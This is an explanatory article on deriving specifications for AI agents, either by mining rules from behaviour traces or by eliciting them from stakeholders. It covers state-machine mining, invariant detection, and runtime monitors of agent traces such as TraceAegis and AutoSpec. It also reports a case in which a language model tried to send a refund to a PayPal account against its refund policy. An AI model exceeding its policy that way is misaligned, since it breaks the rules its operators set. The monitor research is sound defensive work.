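# Inferring an AI agent's specification from behaviour or eliciting it from stakeholders

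## What a specification is and the two ways to obtain one

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a payment. Most agents now rely on a large language model to choose their actions. A specification is a statement of what an agent should and should not do. People can write it as instructions in plain text, as rules a computer can check, or as a reward function, which scores what the agent does.

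Developers can obtain a specification in two ways. They can infer it from behaviour by collecting records of how people or programs already do the task and working out which rules or goals would explain them. Or they can elicit it by asking stakeholders, the people who use, run, pay for or are affected by the agent. The two methods tend to go wrong in different places because inference relies on what people do, while elicitation relies on what they say they want.

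### What a specification does for an agent

For most of the history of software, specifying a program meant saying which output should follow from which input. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that because agents change things outside themselves, someone must also decide what an agent may do, to which resources, under whose authority, and when control returns to a person. In one of their examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart on its own, needs a clinician's approval for the discharge instructions it drafts, and may never sign a discharge order. They complain that development teams bury such decisions in prompts and software settings instead of treating them as requirements.

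Testers and monitors also need a specification to compare the agent with. They work from traces, which are ordered records of what a program, person or agent did in one run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) calls the specification a contract and describes it as the record of what should have happened, as opposed to the trace of what did. Without a specification, nobody can judge whether the events in a trace are right or wrong. Research on agents has nonetheless concentrated on checking them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 355 papers on engineering agents and found that 215 dealt with testing and assurance, while 26 dealt with requirements.

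### Three forms

Plain text is the easiest form to write and read. One widely used test of customer-service agents has a plain-text retail policy that requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before any task and to send refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The weakness of plain text is that a language model has to interpret it and then follow it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave this policy to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, the model tried to send it there.

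Plain text can also leave things out without anyone noticing. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), which works with a 926-word specification of a coding agent, suggests checking for this by giving the text to two engineers, or to two language models, and comparing the programs they produce. The text is ambiguous wherever the programs behave differently.

Checkable rules remove much of that latitude. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds to ordinary logic operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), so that the rule "if a valid invoice arrives, it must eventually be paid" becomes

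□(invoice → ◇paid).

The agent complies whether it pays the next day or months later. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models are bad at judging this kind of pattern just by reading a trace. Before a program can check such a formula, someone or something has to decide which events in the trace count as "invoice" and "paid", which takes judgement when the agent works in ordinary language.

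Kamath and colleagues turned the retail policy into rules of this sort. For example, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. When software enforced the rules, the share of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour that conformed to policy rose from 77.4% to 100%. That figure measures conformity to the formal rules, which can be looser than the plain-text policy. The policy asks for an *existing* gift card, but the formal refund condition they print tests only whether the payment method's name contains "gift card".

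A reward function works differently. It assigns a number to each situation or action, and developers build the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as the easy case: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. In the standard formulation the agent looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that maximises

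V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β·r(s₁,a₁) + β²·r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here r is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising a sum of rewards. The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) review a proof that some divisions of policies into good and bad match no reward function that depends only on the present step and not on the history.

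For example, suppose an agent can offer each customer cash or store credit, and the shop asks only that it treat new and returning customers alike. The two policies that make both groups the same offer are good, and the two that make them different offers are bad. If the offers don't affect who comes next, a policy's value is the reward from new customers plus the reward from returning ones. The values of the two good policies then add up to the same total as the values of the two bad ones. No choice of rewards can therefore rank both good policies above both bad ones, even though the shop's requirement can be stated in one short sentence.

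In practice, developers more often struggle simply because they do not know what numbers to write down. Rawat and Rust give the example of training a robot to clean a table, a task which has no obvious reward function.

### Facts and wishes

A specification, whatever its form, describes how things should be. The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave built their account of requirements on the difference between such statements and statements of fact. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), they borrow two terms from grammar to mark this difference. An indicative statement describes what is the case, while an optative statement expresses a wish about what should be the case.

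Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The mechanism makes visitors' pushes on the barrier alternate with entries, so a statement describing this is indicative. The statement that entries should never outnumber payments is optative, because it describes something the zoo wants and the software controlling the turnstile has to bring about.

An observation that conflicts with a statement has different consequences for the two kinds. If an observer sees two pushes in a row with no entry between them, the statement about pushes is false and the engineers have to correct it. If the observer sees a visitor get in without paying, the zoo still wants visitors to pay, and the turnstile needs repair. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of statement is meant. *Optative vs. indicative moods*, a University of Washington lecture slide, illustrates this with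 Jackson's remark that everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes. One barefoot rider would make the remark false if it is a description, but would be breaking a rule if it is a requirement.

A record of behaviour contains only indicative statements. A log entry can show that a clerk opened an order at 10:02 and issued a refund at 10:04, but not that the clerk should have done so, and an entry for a mistake looks just like an entry for good work. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) similarly distinguishes the properties an agent has from the properties somebody requires of it. He counts people, devices and programs as agents.

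Facts are still indispensable to a specification. Jackson writes the relation between the two as

E, S ⊢ R,

meaning that the requirement R follows from the facts about the environment E together with the specification S. (He and Zave reserve the word "specification" for the behaviour of the machine at the point where it meets the world, a narrower sense than the usual one for AI agents.) Suppose a shop owes money to a customer whose card is closed. The requirement is that the customer gets the money. The relevant fact is that payments to closed cards fail. A specification that bridges the two is to phone the customer and ask for another way to pay. Records of past payments are excellent evidence for E. They contain nothing that would establish R.

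### Where the two methods come from

Anyone who infers a specification therefore has to supply the "should" as an assumption. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002), the founding paper on this approach in program analysis (the use of programs to study other programs), openly acknowledges this. It proposed deriving rules automatically from traces of running software, a method it called specification mining, because programmers were reluctant to write formal specifications themselves.

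Ammons and colleagues state the problem, in one of their first attempts, roughly as follows. Let I be the set of all possible sequences of interactions, and let C be the subset of correct ones. Given a sample from I whose sequences are not marked as correct or incorrect, find a machine that generates exactly C. They point out that this is impossible, because the same sample could occur whatever C was and so offers no basis for choosing. They therefore assume that a program which has passed some tests is mostly right, and hence that common behaviour is often correct.

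Machine learning researchers turned to inference to obtain missing reward functions. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Russell with introducing inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. The method infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it, typically from demonstrations, which are traces that a person produces to show how to do a task. Rawat and Rust describe a parallel line of work in econometrics, where economists estimate people's preferences from their choices over time. Both fields assume that people act to maximise an expected reward, apart from some random disturbance. Even under this assumption, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

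In requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, practitioners obtain specifications by asking people. Zave recalls that she and Jackson took up the field's basic questions because they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood those questions. Their joint framework appeared in full in 1997. Practitioners hold interviews and workshops and show people prototypes. Ge and colleagues also list observation among the techniques, so the two methods overlap. For example, an analyst who watches a clerk at work can also ask the clerk why they do something.

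Stakeholders make optative statements, so the analyst does not have to infer what should happen from what does happen. But they do not say everything. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, calls a written requirement a proxy for the actual need, and notes that clients leave out expectations they did not think to mention or are not aware of. Researchers call such knowledge tacit. Shaw doubts that records will make up for these omissions, since tacit knowledge leaves only a faint "digital shadow" in them. That is surely right about the reasons behind decisions, but a log can capture habits completely.

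### False rules and missing rules

A specification can be wrong in two ways. It can contain a rule that the stakeholders do not want (a false rule) or lack one that they do want (a missing rule). Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give an example of a missing rule. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent picks one with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled that out if they had thought of it.

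Both definitions refer to what the stakeholders want, which nobody can observe directly, so experiments have to use a stand-in. Ellis and Huang, for instance, use the choices the same people make later. Stakeholders may also disagree about a rule, in which case one would count it as false if the specification included it and another would count it as missing if it didn't.

In this invented example, we stipulate what the shop wants to keep things simple. A shop plans to have an AI agent handle its refunds. It wants the agent to look up the order first, get a manager's approval for any refund above $200, phone the customer if the card is closed, and refuse refunds to accounts flagged for fraud. The developers have a log of 1,000 cases that human clerks handled.

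The clerk looked up the order first in 980 of those cases. The log includes 100 refunds above the $200 limit. The clerk split 95 of them into two smaller payments to avoid asking for approval, and the manager approved the other 5. The clerk phoned the customer in all 40 cases with a closed card. No case involved an account flagged for fraud. The developers also interview the manager, who states the approval rule and the fraud rule. She doesn't mention the phone call, and it does not occur to her to say that clerks look up the order.

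| | Inferred from the log | Elicited from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order first | Found (980 of 1,000) | Missing rule |
| Get approval above $200 | Missing rule (5 of 100) | Found |
| Phone the customer if the card is closed | Found (40 of 40) | Missing rule |
| Refuse refunds to flagged accounts | Missing rule (no cases) | Found |
| Split refunds above $200 in two (not wanted) | False rule (95 of 100) | Absent |

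A program that looks for common patterns has good evidence for the lookup rule, which holds in 98% of cases (miners call this share the rule's confidence). It has almost equally good evidence, at 95%, for the rule that large refunds should be split, and the percentages do not show which rule is sound practice and which is an evasion. If the shop used the inferred rules to monitor its staff, the 95 evasions would pass and the 5 properly approved refunds would set off false alarms. Another 1,000 cases from the same clerks would only make the false rule look better supported. The program cannot infer the fraud rule because the situation it covers never arose.

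The interview's only errors here are omissions, though it could easily have produced a false rule if the manager had described a procedure the shop no longer used. An agent built from the manager's answers alone would send refunds to closed cards in about 40 of every 1,000 cases, if the mix of customers stayed the same.

Pooling the two lists would supply all four rules the shop wants, but it would also keep the false one. An agent that followed the pooled list could split a $300 refund into two $150 payments without needing the manager's approval, because neither payment is above $200.

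## Mining rules from records of programs and AI agents

Specification mining started with software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programs call. Many of these functions work properly only when called in a certain order. To receive connections over a network, for example, a program has to create a socket (an endpoint for communication), bind it to an address, set it to listen, accept each connection and then close the socket.

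Ammons and colleagues proposed recovering such rules from programs that already use the library. Even a faulty program can yield the right rule. In their socket example, the program has a path that returns without closing its socket, but most runs never take that path, so most traces show the full correct order. A checking tool can then compare the program's code with the mined rule and find the faulty path.

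### From traces to a state machine

The method has four steps. First, modified versions of the library's functions record every call, with its arguments and return value. A raw trace mixes calls on many sockets, so a second program links each call that creates or changes an object to the later calls that use it. An expert has to specify, once for each library, which calls change an object and which only use it.

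The third step cuts the linked trace into short scenarios. The user picks a type of call to start from, such as accepting a connection, and the program collects a limited number of linked calls before and after each call of that type. It also replaces the values in each scenario with standard names, so that scenarios that do the same thing look the same. For example, sockets 7 and 8 in one scenario and sockets 7 and 10 in another become x0 and x1 in both.

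Finally, a learning algorithm turns the scenarios into a state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows labelled with calls. A sequence of calls obeys the specification if it follows a path from the start state to the end state. Since rare behaviour may be a bug, the program calculates how likely a scenario is to cross each arrow and deletes the unlikely ones. Raw counts would be misleading because scenarios may cross the arrows inside a loop 10,000 times and the single arrow leading into it only 5 times, even though every scenario has to cross that entry arrow.

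Ammons and colleagues tried this on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix computers. In X11, the selection is the text a user has marked for copying. The manual requires a program that claims the selection to pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim, such as a mouse click. When the researchers mined the traces of all their programs together, they did not find this rule, because several traces broke it.

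They then brought in an expert. They mined a provisional rule from one program's trace and checked the next program's trace against it. Whenever a trace failed the check, the expert decided whether the program was wrong or the rule was too narrow, and the researchers mined again with the traces the expert had accepted. Of 16 programs, 5 broke the manual's rule. Two of these had bugs, and the other three used the selection harmlessly for a purpose the manual did not cover. The final machine had six states and nine arrows and matched the manual closely.

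The experiment succeeded, but it relied heavily on an expert, who inspected 12 of the 16 traces and could judge them because the manual already stated the rule. Developers who turn to mining because they have no specification would not have a stated rule to judge traces against.

### Merging states with the same future

The learning algorithm is a variant of k-tails, a method from 1972 that treats two points in a process as the same if the same things can happen next. Take three invented traces from a refund desk:

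1. look up, refund
2. look up, phone, refund
3. look up, phone, phone, refund

The algorithm first builds a tree in which traces share a path until they differ. This tree has three states between the start and the ends.

| State | Steps so far | What can follow within one step | What can follow within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | look up | refund; phone | refund; phone, refund; phone, phone |
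| B | look up, phone | refund; phone | refund; phone, refund |
| C | look up, phone, phone | refund | refund |

It then merges states whose continuations match for the next k steps. With k = 1, A and B match, since a refund or a phone call can follow either one. Merging them turns the phone arrow between A and B into a loop, so the machine accepts any number of phone calls before the refund. With k = 2, A and B differ, because only A can lead to two more phone calls. The algorithm then merges only the end states, so the machine accepts only the three original traces.

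*Adversarial Specification Mining* (Kang and Lo, 2020) describes a trade-off in choosing k, where a small k leads to more wrong merges and a large k gives a machine that generalises too little. We can't tell from the three traces whether the shop would accept a third phone call.

More traces would not remove the difficulty. Ammons and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no method can reliably recover the right machine from correct examples alone, because any finite set of examples also fits a machine that accepts only those examples. They therefore also use how often each sequence occurs. Their variant of k-tails merges two states if they are about equally likely to produce the same continuations.

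### Conditions that always hold and rules that usually hold

Some rules concern the values of a program's variables instead of the order of events. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) introduced a way to find these rules, which became the tool Daikon. Daikon records variables' values at fixed points, such as the start and end of a function, and tests candidate conditions against them. It discards a candidate as soon as one recorded value contradicts it and reports those that remain. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples of these conditions: a value is constant, is never zero, stays within a range, or depends linearly on another value.

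The invariants are only "likely" because the next run may violate them. Given the log of 1,000 refund cases from the earlier example, Daikon would not report a $200 maximum for single payments, because the manager approved five larger ones. Without those five cases, it would report that maximum, and a developer might mistake the clerks' evasion for a limit built into the system.

This all-or-nothing test is too strict for human work. The clerks skipped the lookup in 20 cases, and a single exception would be enough to discard the rule. Many miners therefore tolerate exceptions and rank rules by two measures. Kang and Lo define a rule's support as the number of times a trace could have contradicted the rule and did not. Confidence puts that number in proportion:

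confidence = support ÷ number of chances to contradict the rule.

Suppose the developers keep every rule with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Candidate rule | Chances | Support | Confidence | Kept? | Does the shop want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order first | 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| Phone the customer if the card is closed | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Split refunds above $200 in two | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
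| Get approval for refunds above $200 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Refuse refunds to flagged accounts | 0 | 0 | – | No | Yes |

A threshold of 0.96 would drop the splitting rule and keep the lookup rule, but the developers would have no reason to choose it unless they already knew which rule was bad. If the clerks had split 99 of the 100 large refunds, no threshold could have kept the lookup rule and dropped the splitting rule. Requiring more support, such as a minimum of 50 instances, would wrongly drop the phone call rule.

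### Two causes of error

The method gets large refunds wrong because it treats frequent behaviour as correct. It therefore infers a false rule (split the refund) and misses a real one (get approval). Correcting both mistakes requires information that isn't in the log, from someone who knows that the shop wants a manager to look at these refunds.

The fraud rule, by contrast, is missing because nobody with a flagged account asked for a refund. Kang and Lo mention a convention that sets confidence to 1 when a rule had no chance to fail. Under this convention, both "refuse every flagged account" and "pay every flagged account at once" have a confidence of 1. Requiring a support of at least 1 removes both and leaves no rule about flagged accounts. If the log has a field for the flag, Daikon would report that its value is always "no". This describes the customers but gives a clerk no guidance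 on handling a flagged account.

Longer records help with this second problem because a flagged customer will probably appear eventually, but the shop presumably wants the rule before that happens.

### Searching for counterexamples

Developers can also create the missing cases on purpose. Earlier work had found that mined specifications were still inaccurate, and Kang and Lo suspected that the tests supplying the traces left out uncommon but legitimate uses. Their tool, DICE, mines ordering rules that hold without exception in the traces of existing tests, then tries to find a counterexample to each one. The rules follow six templates, such as "a must come after b" and "b never follows a".

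It does so by generating tests, scoring how close each is to a counterexample, and breeding new tests from the best. For a rule that b must come before a, a test that breaks the rule scores 0. A test in which b comes before a scores 0.33, because deleting or replacing b may be enough to break the rule. A test with only one of the two events scores 0.66, and a test with neither scores 1.

Kang and Lo give the example of a data structure whose tests suggest that it reports being non-empty only after a call to *push*, which adds an item. Replacing *push* with *pushAll*, which also adds items, refutes the rule. If 100 generations of tests produce no counterexample, DICE stops searching and keeps the rule. It then builds a state machine from the old and new traces, blocking any merge of states that would violate a surviving rule.

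The researchers evaluated DICE on 11 Java library classes for which correct state machines were available. For each class, they generated random sequences from DICE's machine and the correct one, then checked whether each machine accepted the other's sequences. On average, the correct machines accepted 87.8% of the sequences from DICE's machines (precision), and DICE's machines accepted 88.3% of the sequences from the correct ones (recall). A leading miner of the time, which used a neural network and randomly generated tests, averaged 77.3% precision and 67.3% recall. DICE did much worse on ArrayList, Java's standard list class, with 31.4% precision and 27.3% recall.

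For three of the classes, human experts had marked every possible rule of the six types as true or false. Kang and Lo had DICE try to refute all of these rules. It refuted 1,740 of the 1,865 false ones, or 93%, while an unmodified test generator left more than four times as many false rules unrefuted. But the experts had found only 133 true rules, so nearly half of the rules that DICE left unrefuted were still false. When true rules are this rare, a miner has to eliminate almost all the false ones before its output becomes trustworthy.

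DICE addresses gaps in the record, but not the confusion of frequent with correct, because it still needs a way to determine whether a new test shows correct use, and it relies on the software itself for that. If a call raises an error, DICE ignores that call and everything after it. It also throws out tests that leave files open, and it counts everything else as legitimate. This is reasonable for a Java list, whose code largely determines what its callers may do.

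If the developers ran such a search on a test copy of the refund system, however, one test might create a flagged account and ask for a refund. If the system paid without an error, DICE would add the payment to the record as correct use. It would find the fraud rule only if a programmer had already built it into the system. It would also accept two payments of $150 for the same order if the system made both without an error.

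### State machines from agent traces

AI agents produce many traces, which developers can mine in much the same way. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues built state machines from twelve public datasets. The datasets contain between 184 and 8,337 traces each and cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and safety tests.

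Cho and colleagues reduce every message in a trace to a short label, usually the name of the tool the agent called. They then build a tree, as k-tails does, but merge states that share the same last action, not the same future. The three refund-desk traces would give a start state and one state each for *look up*, *phone* and *refund*, with a loop on *phone*. The machine always has one more state than there are kinds of action, so the twelve machines, with 6 to 42 kinds of action, have 7 to 43 states. Each takes about a tenth of a second or less to build. The machines could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in traces kept back for testing.

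The machine's state depends only on the last action, so it allows the same steps after a phone call whether or not the agent looked up the order first. It also generally cannot express the rule that approval must come at some point before a large refund. The last stage of the method deletes any transition that occurs only once in the dataset, unless the state has no other exit. If a manager approved only one refund in a year of records, this could delete the path to the approval.

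The machines were useful for predicting failure, but not through how well a run fitted them, as one might expect of a specification. Cho and colleagues measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and fit to the machine also gave about 0.5, so conformity to the usual pattern did not indicate success.

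Training a classifier on features such as how often a run visited each state and how improbable its steps were gave much better results. The classifier scored 0.94 on customer service for a telecoms company and 0.80 on a set of coding tasks, where simpler statistics scored 0.72. Training it required runs already marked as successes or failures.

On the same coding tasks, a monitor that stops runs early had an F1 score of 0.904, which is a weaker result than it looks. F1 combines precision (here the share of flagged runs that fail) and recall (the share of failing runs that the monitor flags), and the best possible score is 1. Because 84.3% of these runs failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.914, as the researchers point out. The machine's features reached an AUROC of 0.66 at about the point where the monitor steps in.

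Cho and colleagues also conclude that the harness, their term for the tools, tasks and prompts surrounding the model, shapes an agent's behaviour more than the model does. Their evidence comes from customer-service runs by four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Machines built from one model's runs could replay 96% to 99% of the steps taken by another. A machine built from all four models' runs replays each model's runs completely, but this is weaker evidence because the machine already includes those steps.

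This supports the narrower claim that different models call tools in similar orders in these customer-service tasks. To compare the model's influence with the harness's, the researchers would also have needed to run one model in several harnesses on the same task, which they did not do. Failures varied more between models than tool order did. A classifier trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877, which fell to 0.786 when it predicted another model's failures. Still, if the narrower claim is right, much of what a miner extracts from an agent's traces is the design of the agent's tools, which the developers already knew.

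### Rules from runs assumed to be normal

Rules about order don't explain why an agent takes a step. In *TRACEAEGIS*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) present a monitor that mines the usual order of tool calls and the conditions under which they occur. It uses only the tool calls with their inputs and outputs, so it works without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of the two agents they tested it on directs patients at a clinic. It matches a patient's symptoms to medical departments and fetches a checklist from each department.

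The order of the departments can vary harmlessly. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may get the orthopaedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one. TraceAegis therefore arranges the tools in levels, treats tools on the same level as interchangeable, and splits the run into one unit that leads to orthopaedics and another that leads to psychiatry. A language model then summarises the conditions in similar units. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain in another, the resulting rule allows both.

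A new run triggers an alarm if it contains a unit that never occurred before, or if its units follow a familiar order but the condition fails, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

The researchers collected 1,300 normal runs for each agent and constructed 300 abnormal ones. TraceAegis, using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the agent that handles a company's purchase requests. The same model without the mined rules scored 0.850 and 0.842. In a technology company's internal security exercise, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences.

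For the clinic, the reported precision, recall and accuracy imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs. That is a good result in a test where half the runs are abnormal, but if only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the same rate would produce about 33 false alarms for each abnormal run.

TraceAegis treats behaviour as normal if something similar has happened before, with no minimum number of times. By design, later runs can add to the relations it has found between tools but cannot cancel them. If the shop used its refund log as the record of normal runs, both the split refunds and the refunds without a lookup would pass. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents valid requests and making sure the tools responded as expected. A company that mines its own logs can't be sure that the recorded runs met these conditions.

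### Rules from runs that people have labelled

People can also judge the runs. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) starts from safety rules that experts have written for an agent and refines them with traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

The AutoSpec program applies the current rules to the labelled traces and collects the mistakes, which are safe traces that set off an alarm and unsafe ones that did not. A logic solver then looks for the smallest combination of conditions that holds in the missed unsafe traces but not in the false alarms. AutoSpec uses these conditions to propose changes to the rules, tries each change on the labelled traces, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

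For example, an expert's rule might block every destructive file operation. If people have labelled deleting temporary files as safe, AutoSpec can add an exception for those files. If it finds an unsafe deletion by a command the rule doesn't cover, it can add a rule for that command. The output remains a short list of conditions that a person can read and edit.

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. The experts' original rules for code raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trace, while those for robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces. AutoSpec improved F1 from 0.698 to 0.980 for code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for robots.

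The robot score probably overstates the method's performance. The dataset has only 52 unsafe robot traces, so the evaluation seems to include traces that AutoSpec had already used to refine the rules. In a separate test, the researchers refined the rules on 70% of the tasks and applied them to the other 30%, where F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The code result may also be somewhat too high, because a language model wrote the safe code traces under instructions to avoid triggering the security conditions, which probably made them easier to tell from the unsafe ones.

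Labels add human judgement to the log by recording whether a person finds a particular run acceptable. A log entry records that a clerk split a refund, and the label "unacceptable" adds that the clerk should not have. Suppose a reviewer rejected the 95 split refunds among the 100 large ones and accepted the 5 approved ones. A program could then recover the approval rule even though the rule's confidence is only 0.05. The developers are in effect asking a stakeholder again, but the stakeholder only has to judge cases rather than formulate the rule.

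This keeps frequent behaviour from being mistaken for correct behaviour, provided that the reviewer notices what is wrong. A reviewer who saw the two $150 payments on separate screens might well accept both. Labels can't help to find the fraud rule, because the log has no flagged account to label. AutoSpec also builds its rules from a fixed list of 16 to 24 conditions for each domain, so no rule can refer to "the account is flagged" unless someone has included that condition in the list.

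### Why an agent's own runs show its habits

Without such judgements, rules mined from an agent's own runs describe what the agent tends to do. Ammons and colleagues could assume that programs in wide use were mostly right, but records of agents often don't justify that assumption. In one of the web-browsing datasets that Cho and colleagues used, only 13.4% of the runs succeeded, and in one of the two coding datasets about 16% did. A miner that looked for the most common behaviour in either dataset would mostly describe failed runs.

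Newer agents complete far more of their tasks, but an agent can break a rule while completing a task. If an agent sent every refund wherever the customer asked, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to do in the PayPal case, a miner would report this behaviour as a rule with a confidence of 1, and developers who then checked the agent against that rule would find no violations.

Mined habits are more useful for detecting change. When developers replace the model or add a tool, they can compare the new runs with a state machine built from the old ones. Some differences will be new faults and others will be fixes to old faults, and developers need to know what the agent is supposed to do to tell them apart.

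## Inferring goals from demonstrations

A mined rule describes what people do, so it gives little guidance once the situation changes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal behind the behaviour, because goals carry over to new situations. Someone who knows how a taxi driver weighs speed against awkward turns can predict routes the driver has never taken.

### Finding a reward that explains behaviour

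Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, developed methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. They started from a policy known to be optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so. There are many, including a reward of 0 for everything, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. To choose among the others, they suggested taking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently.

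Assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally works badly when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The clerks in the refund example looked up the order in 980 cases and skipped the lookup in 20. If both actions are optimal in the same situation, they must be equally good, so the only reward functions that fit are those under which the lookup makes no difference. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that often no reward function makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

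### The noisily rational model

Their solution was to assume that people usually choose well but not always. In its common form, the noisily rational model gives the probability that a person produces a trajectory τ, meaning one complete sequence of situations and actions:

P(τ) = exp(β·R(τ)) ÷ Z.

R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Z is the sum of exp(β·R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a very large β the person almost always chooses the best trajectory. (The earlier formula for V used β for the discount factor, which is γ from here on.)

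Suppose a person who can have A or B picks A 73% of the time. Z cancels out when we compare the two options:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = exp(β·(R(A) − R(B))).

The left side is 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1. So β times the reward difference is about 1, and we can infer only this product from the choices.

| Person | β | Reward difference | Product | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
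| Careless, with a strong preference | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| In between | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Careful, with a weak preference | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 73% |

This hardly matters for one person whose β stays the same. If the same person picks C over D 88% of the time, the product is about 2, so the second preference is twice as strong as the first whatever β is. But it matters a lot when two stakeholders disagree, because their choices alone don't show who cares more.

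Demonstrations also depend on what the person pays attention to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β, and only the product of that β and the feature's weight in the reward affects the demonstrations. The varying distances could therefore mean either that distance from the laptop is unimportant or that the person wasn't attending to it. Their program asks the person about such features.

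Even a correct inference recovers only the demonstrator's goal, which may differ from that of whoever is paying for the agent. The clerks split 95 of the 100 large refunds, so under the model β times the reward difference is ln(95 ÷ 5), or about 2.9, in favour of splitting. That figure could accurately measure how much the clerks dislike asking for approval.

### Fitting the model to taxi drivers

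Ziebart and colleagues used the model to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles it covers on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is the weighted sum of these counts, and the task is to find the weights. (They leave out β, which amounts to absorbing it into the weights.)

The program starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the probability of each route. From these probabilities it calculates the expected average counts, such as miles of interstate per trip. It raises the weight on interstate miles if the drivers used more interstate than expected, and lowers it if they used less. It repeats this until the expected and actual counts agree.

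Many sets of route probabilities would produce the same average counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the counts. Maximising entropy leads to the exponential formula.

The researchers collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403, giving the model each trip's start and destination. The model's most probable route covered 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72.4% for a method that picked the fastest route from the roads' speeds. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. The best rival method of inferring rewards came close, with 77.7% and 50.8% on the same two measures.

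The inferred weights predict drivers' routes better than the assumption that drivers want to save time, though on nearly half the trips the prediction was wrong for more than a tenth of the route. The test also can't show that the weights reflect the drivers' real reasons, because different weights might have predicted the same routes.

This procedure gives no weight to a feature that never varies. Since no customer in the refund log had a flagged account, the expected and actual numbers of refunds to flagged accounts are both 0, whatever the weight is. Inferring goals therefore misses the fraud rule, as mining did.

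### What behaviour leaves undetermined

More data would improve the estimates, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited records of people who really were noisily rational. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why with a simple count. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. Unlimited observation reveals the probability of every action in every situation, but the probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers, one for each situation, undetermined.

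Those free numbers correspond to how much the person values being in each situation, given everything that may follow. Someone may take an action because they enjoy it or because of what it leads to, and an observer cannot tell which from their choices.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, turns one reward function into another that produces the same choices. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, with 0 for situations in which the task is over. The new reward function is

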